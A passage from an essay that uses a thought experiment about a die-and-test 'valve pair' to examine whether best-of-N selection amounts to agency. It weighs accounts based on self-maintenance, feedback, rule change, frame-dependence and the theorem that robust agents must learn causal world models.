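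- A predictive process can set up a selective one. Someone may hold an art contest because they expect it to find good art. The contest then selects among the entries, while the artists try to predict what will win.

If beliefs about the outside world are what matter, a system needs an internal model to be a predictive optimiser, and no number of rounds can replace that model.

### Is natural selection an agent?

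If repetition and inheritance were enough for agency, natural selection would be an agent. This differs from saying that evolved animals are agents, since a pigeon can pursue food even if the process that produced pigeons has no goal.

Natural selection might be called an agent because it adapts. If an antibiotic kills most of the bacteria in a population, later generations may become resistant, and a different antibiotic would favour different changes. This is the kind of response the causal test is meant to detect. Imagining that Mother Nature chooses whatever helps organisms reproduce can also be a convenient way to predict evolution.

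However, natural selection has no foresight. Dennett contrasts it with a designer who knows what task needs doing, whereas in evolution ends and means emerge together, and selection keeps whatever is a local improvement. It is also hard to say what its goal would be. Trees that compete for light grow tall trunks, which take a lot of energy and material, although all of them could get as much light if they all stayed short. Selection favours each small advantage over the neighbours, whether or not the result is best for the forest.

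AlphaEvolve has a clearer target than natural selection, because its users write the evaluator before the search begins. In that respect, it is a better candidate for an agent, even though it has run for far fewer rounds. So the number of rounds alone can't be a good measure of agency.

### A threshold or another gradient?

The second round makes a real difference because results can then affect what the generator proposes. This partly answers the filter objection, since the goal now influences both the search for candidates and the choice among them. But this threshold for agency is almost as low as the causal test's second candidate, since a generator that occasionally copied one step from an earlier winner would pass it.

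Above that point, inheritance varies by degree. In the ten-step example, if each copy redraws all ten steps, it inherits nothing, and ten rounds of ten candidates succeed 9.3% of the time, the same as one round of 100. The success rate rises to 68% if each copy redraws five steps, and to 95.5% if it redraws only one.

Memory and planning can be partial too. Iterative Agent Decoding passed back only the first 200 to 300 tokens (short pieces of text) of its best and worst web pages. AgenticEvolve's model writes a summary of its history when the conversation gets too long, and can run up to ten experiments before each submission. A designer could raise any of these limits gradually, so there is no obvious point at which more memory or planning turns a loop into an agent.

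A higher threshold could require a system to choose its tests based on what it has learned. AgenticEvolve would meet this requirement, while random copying and editing would not. But a valve pair would also meet it if given a checklist of failed plans and a rule against trying them again. The checklist makes the search more efficient, but it seems unlikely to turn a filter into an agent.

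## Accounts that require internal structure

A checklist of failed plans makes the valve pair search more efficiently, but it doesn't make the pair seem any more like an agent. Several accounts try to explain what is missing by requiring certain parts or a certain kind of organisation, so performance alone isn't enough. Kagan and colleagues point out that the best poker player can lose through bad luck, and that two systems can perform equally well with very different workings. The valve pair with fifty candidates and a planner who fails once in two hundred jobs are two such systems.

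Philosophers and researchers developed these accounts for cells, robots and AI assistants. Applying them to best-of-N is new analysis, and some of the conclusions are debatable.

### Systems that keep themselves going

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) requires an agent to define its own boundary, actively shape its interaction with its surroundings, and regulate that interaction by its own norms. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. A person with Parkinson's tremors is an individual and the source of the movements, but the tremors fail the third condition because they don't follow any norm. A kitten being warmed by its mother has a norm, since it must stay warm to survive, but it fails the second condition because the mother is the one acting.

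The valve pair fails the first condition. An agent's parts are processes that depend on one another, and each would run down on its own, but the pair's die would roll just as well without the test valve. Barandiaran and colleagues contrast a real individual with a desk, a lamp and a computer, which people group as a "workplace" although no process unites them.

Whether an automated valve pair meets the second condition is arguable. An agent has to change the conditions of the interaction, as a diver does by jumping off a cliff, but it doesn't have to supply the energy for its movements, since a gliding bird acts even though the wind carries it. The valve pair may meet this requirement because it determines which plan reaches the blocked valve. But Barandiaran and colleagues also say that an isolated internal module can't be what drives an agent. In a footnote, they argue that a subsystem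 works like an outside constraint if it applies a fixed norm whatever state the rest of the system is in, as the selector does.

The pair also lacks norms of its own. Barandiaran and colleagues accept norms that come from society, so a borrowed goal alone doesn't disqualify the pair. But the individual has to adopt those norms, and they suggest that success or failure should then affect it. An apprentice who keeps failing might lose the job, while the valve pair stays the same whether or not its plan works.

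Adding more candidates wouldn't change any of this, but adding a waterwheel might. Suppose water flowing through the opened valve turns a wheel that powers both the die-rolling and the tests. Each success stores enough power for one more job, so a single failure stops the machine for good. Rolling, testing and power now depend on one another. The machine arguably has a boundary and a norm of its own, although its fixed selection rule still counts against calling it an agent.

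On average, this machine would attempt 1.1 jobs with one candidate, 1.2 with two and 194 with fifty. The machine keeps itself going only because of the wheel, and the number of candidates affects how long it does so.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, set a stricter standard. They distinguish four conditions:

- Autonomy means that a system regenerates the structures that make its own processes possible, as a cell rebuilds its membrane.
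- Goal-directedness means that its activity tends to keep it viable.
- Agency begins when the system also adjusts its interaction with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures, using an ability that arises from its own organisation.
- Open-endedness means that it can remake the norms, measurements and means of action that define its future options.

They argue that stable behaviour is too weak a test, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats show it, as cells do. They direct this criticism partly at Barandiaran and colleagues, which seems unfair, since the earlier paper also required norms generated from within. But the newer account requires more. The waterwheel machine isn't autonomous in its sense, because it can't replace a worn die or repair the wheel.

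The original valve pair isn't autonomous either, and opening valves does nothing to keep it viable. It isn't open-ended, because it can't add an eleventh plan or change what the test measures. Anticipation is the most arguable condition. Testing a plan on the spare valve shows what the plan will do before anyone tries it on the blocked one, which is a kind of looking ahead, but the owner supplied the spare valve, and the test serves the owner's future rather than the pair's.

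Neither account limits agency to living things by definition. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that the interdependent processes could be patterns of brain activity or social habits. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk draws on their conditions to ask whether systems made up of people and machines can be autonomous agents. A valve-clearing firm that includes the owner, the technician and the pair might qualify, because it earns money by opening valves and spends it on wages and spare parts. But it could also qualify with an experienced fitter instead of the pair, so its agency wouldn't come from selecting among candidates.

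These accounts also allow gradual change. Barandiaran and colleagues say that norms can be stronger or weaker, and López-Díaz and Gershenson reject all-or-none judgements of agency in favour of a profile of conditions. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from self-sustaining protocells to human autonomy. But the change is in how a system maintains and regulates itself, and a valve pair with a thousand candidates maintains and regulates itself no more than a pair with two does.

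### Five elements, or three

Ferreira's minimum for agency, the five elements introduced earlier, doesn't include self-maintenance.

| Element | What it involves | The valve pair |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A standing commitment with a target, a priority, and conditions for keeping or ending it | Partly present: the rule supplies a target |
| Perception | Information about the situation | Partly present: the pair registers test results |
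| Appraisal | Weighing what matters here and now | Arguable |
| Constrained selection | Choosing the best of the permitted behaviours | Partly present: the pair picks the highest-scoring plan |
| Feedback | Revising the system in light of what happened | Missing: every job starts with the same die and rule |

Whether the pair performs appraisal is arguable. The tests estimate what each possible behaviour would lead to, which Ferreira's formal definition includes, but that is at most a small part of appraisal. Nothing in the pair assesses whether this valve matters more than another job, or whether opening it now would flood a room where people are working.

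The pair lacks feedback, which is enough to exclude it at every N. Drawing more candidates doesn't make any of the five elements more complete. Feeding earlier winners back to the generator, as AlphaEvolve does, would supply some feedback, but appraisal would still be in doubt.

Ferreira calls behaviour "deliberative" if a system generates candidates, scores them and selects among them, which is very like best-of-N. But a system can behave this way without being an agent. If a system falls below the minimum but someone has authorised it to do a task, Ferreira calls it a "delegated system". Even a thermostat qualifies, because the person who sets the temperature gives it a task and can take the task away. The valve pair would also qualify.

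The minimum is less sharp than a list of five elements suggests, because partial presence is enough. If the pair had a logbook that slightly changed the die after every hundredth job, it would be hard to say whether that was enough feedback. Ferreira's framework is theoretical and includes no experiments, so the case for these particular five elements rests on argument.

In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) require only three things for what they call functional agency. The system must generate actions that serve an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They exclude thermostats because they have no model of outcomes and their behaviour is fixed.

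The valve pair fits this account better than it fits any of the other structural accounts. It outputs plans that serve an objective, and it switches plans when a different one starts to work. During a job, it keeps a record of which plans opened the test valve. If that record counts as a representation of outcomes, the pair qualifies from the second candidate onward, because that is when the record first affects the choice.

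Drawing more candidates lengthens the pair's record but doesn't make it more sophisticated. Miehling and colleagues rank models of outcomes by whether they capture correlations, the effects of actions, or what would have happened if past actions had been different. The record lists the effects of actions the pair has tried, but even after a million draws it wouldn't show what would have happened if the technician had oiled the valve first.

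### Rules that change with use

Kagan and colleagues propose a condition that they consider necessary for agency but not sufficient. Their Class I systems react without memory and pass information on without changing its kind. Class II systems can remember, and can transform information in ways that nobody could reverse, but they do so by a fixed rule. In Class III, the rule itself changes with the system's past outputs:

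R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t

T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

Here I_t is the input at time t, R_t is the output, ε_t is random noise and T_t is the rule that turns input into output. G determines how the rule changes for the next round. Only Class III systems can be agents.

The valve pair is probably Class II. It has to store its test results until it chooses, and nobody could work out all fifty draws from the one plan it outputs. But its rule never changes, so it fails the condition however many candidates it tests.

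A generator could meet this condition without a selector. Suppose that each time the die produces a plan, that plan becomes slightly more likely on the next roll. The die's outputs now change its rule, which puts it in Class III, although it is no better at opening valves. Meeting the condition is therefore no sign that a system pursues a goal. The example doesn't refute the condition, since Kagan and colleagues never say that it is sufficient.

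The line between Class II and Class III also depends on what we count as the rule. The Class II example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it received earlier. The Class III example adds a mechanism that slowly adjusts the memristor's sensitivity. In simulations, the ordinary memristor's response to a repeating signal settled into a fixed loop, while the adaptive one's response kept drifting.

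That difference is real, but past activity affects how both devices respond to the next signal. If we treat sensitivity as part of the device's memory, the adaptive memristor also follows a fixed rule. The same choice arises for evolutionary search. We could treat a database of past winners as extra memory for a fixed program, or as part of the rule that generates candidates, in which case the rule keeps changing.

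### Does every threshold depend on a frame?

On most of these accounts, adding feedback or self-maintenance to the valve pair could change the verdict, but adding candidates could not. They place the threshold in the architecture rather than in selection pressure. Abel and colleagues would object to the idea that there is one true threshold of this kind. The four parts of agency that, in their view, depend on an observer's choices come from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, with adaptation counted separately:

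- For the boundary, they use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of someone holding a stick, which could be part of the person or part of the surroundings. The test valve could likewise be part of the pair or part of its environment.
- For the source of action, the answer depends on which causal variables the observer includes. Merging the valve pair's variables made an agent appear in the causal test.
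- For goals, the observer needs some principle for ruling out trivial ones that any behaviour would satisfy.
- For adaptation, a fixed rule counts as adaptive if any change in output is enough, and as non-adaptive if the rule itself has to change.

The choice about adaptation explains why the two accounts disagree over the valve pair. The pair's output changes when a different plan works, so it passes Kenton and colleagues' causal test, but its rule stays the same, so it fails Kagan and colleagues' condition.

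If Abel and colleagues are right, the claim "the pair becomes an agent once it has feedback" is incomplete without a frame of reference, just as a statement of a train's speed would be. There can still be a sharp threshold within one frame, but another frame may put it elsewhere or have none. They make a philosophical argument without a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

A defender of a single threshold can reply that some systems create their own boundaries. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every agent needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, that observer would need another observer, and so on forever. A cell, for example, maintains its membrane whether or not anyone is watching. This is a good answer to the idea that all boundaries are arbitrary, but someone still has to decide which processes to examine and for how long. For example, the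 waterwheel machine sustains itself over an afternoon but not over the twenty years in which its bearings wear out.

Another reply is that some frames are better than others. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power might guide the choice. If a bacterium counts as an agent and a gas as a non-agent under every useful frame, the need for a frame makes little difference. It matters much more for the valve pair, whose classification varies between reasonable frames. So the defender can keep the clear cases but has a much weaker argument for one exact dividing line.

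Frame-dependence doesn't support the view that selection pressure creates agents, either. On these accounts, going from twenty-two candidates to twenty-three adds no new part to the system, however we draw its boundary or label its rule.

### Must a robust agent contain a model?

The accounts so far begin with a list of required parts. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, instead begin with good performance and prove that it requires a certain structure. This might seem to show that a sufficiently reliable valve pair must contain something like a planner's knowledge.

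They consider an agent making a decision in an environment whose variables affect one another. The environment can shift in many ways. For example, someone might set a variable to a particular value, or choose at random between several such changes. The agent knows which shift has taken place, including the odds if it was random.

If the agent's regret (its shortfall from the best possible policy) stays small across all these shifts, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from its choices, for almost all environments of the kind the result covers. When regret is small, the model's error is at most roughly proportional to it, and the model is exact if the agent is perfect. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good choices for every shift.

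An agent's choices can reveal a model. Suppose cold weather makes a valve rust with an unknown probability a. Plan A opens only rusty valves, and plan B opens only clean ones. We tell the agent that the weather was cold, but that with probability q someone has since fitted a clean valve. The chance of rust is then (1 − q)a, so a good agent chooses A if this is above one half and B if it is below. We raise q until the agent switches. If it switches at q = 0.375, then a must be 0.5/0.625, or 0.8, so we have learned how strongly cold weather causes rust just by watching the agent choose.

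The original theorem covers tasks where the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine whether the agent succeeds. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents that change the environment through their actions, such as carrying out a valve plan.

With fifty candidates, the valve pair's regret is only half a percentage point whichever of the ten plans works. Yet nothing in the die or the selector's rule looks like a model of valves. Given its assumptions, the theorem doesn't imply that the pair must contain one, though Richens and Everitt don't discuss such a pair.

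Their conclusion concerns agents that adapt to a new environment without retraining in it. In their example, a doctor moves to a new ward and knows that the patients there have received a certain treatment. The doctor has to judge each patient's risk without making random decisions to see what happens. The valve pair, however, adapts by making random attempts. If we took away the test valve and told the pair that the screw thread now runs the other way, it would do no better than the die.

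Richens and Everitt also apply the theorem to learning methods that receive data from each new environment. In that case, the causal model only has to be recoverable from all the data together. The valve pair's data is its test results. Someone who watched the pair through many changes could work out which plan works in which conditions, but that information would come from the test valve. The pair is a selective optimiser rather than a predictive one because it tests plans in the world, where a planner would use a model.

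The basic pair doesn't even keep its regret low under every shift. Suppose that on each trial, and again on the real job, there is a 75% chance that only plan 3 works and a 25% chance that only plan 7 does. The best policy is to always choose plan 3, which succeeds 75% of the time. With a very large number of candidates, the pair picks at random among the plans that passed, so it outputs plan 3 75% of the time and plan 7 the rest. It therefore succeeds 62.5% of the time, and adding candidates can't close the gap.

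Testing each plan many times and comparing the averages would fix this. The pair would then have a table of success rates, which is closer to a model. But the table wouldn't show why plan 3 usually works, and the pair would have to rebuild it after every change.

It is reasonable to call the spare valve a model, in the way that a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel is, if it lies inside the pair's boundary. But the pair didn't learn this model, and somebody has to rebuild it whenever the blocked valve changes. The pair also can't use it to predict the effects of a change that hasn't happened yet unless someone alters the spare valve first.

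An older result, the good regulator theorem, has a similar limit. Richens and Everitt point out that, strictly, the theorem establishes only that some optimal controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, though people often take it to mean that any good controller must contain a model of what it controls. The valve pair comes close to having a fixed response to each state when N is large, because it almost always outputs whichever plan works.

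*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an optimal agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't need to learn the probabilities with which its actions change the state of the world. This is another reason not to infer a model from success at a single step. The paper also finds that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new tasks in the same environment.

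Some AI systems appear to contain models. Richens and Everitt cite a language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, and when they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. If such a system generated the valve plans, it could contribute knowledge that the die lacks.

Heavy selection makes this difference hard to see from the outside. Suppose we change the valve and describe the change to two generators, one with a good model and the other the die, but allow no tests. The generator with the model might produce the working plan 60% of the time, while the die would still produce it 10% of the time. If a selector then tests fifty draws from each, both generator-selector pairs succeed more than 99% of the time. A generator's first proposal is therefore better evidence of whether it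 has a model than the best of fifty.
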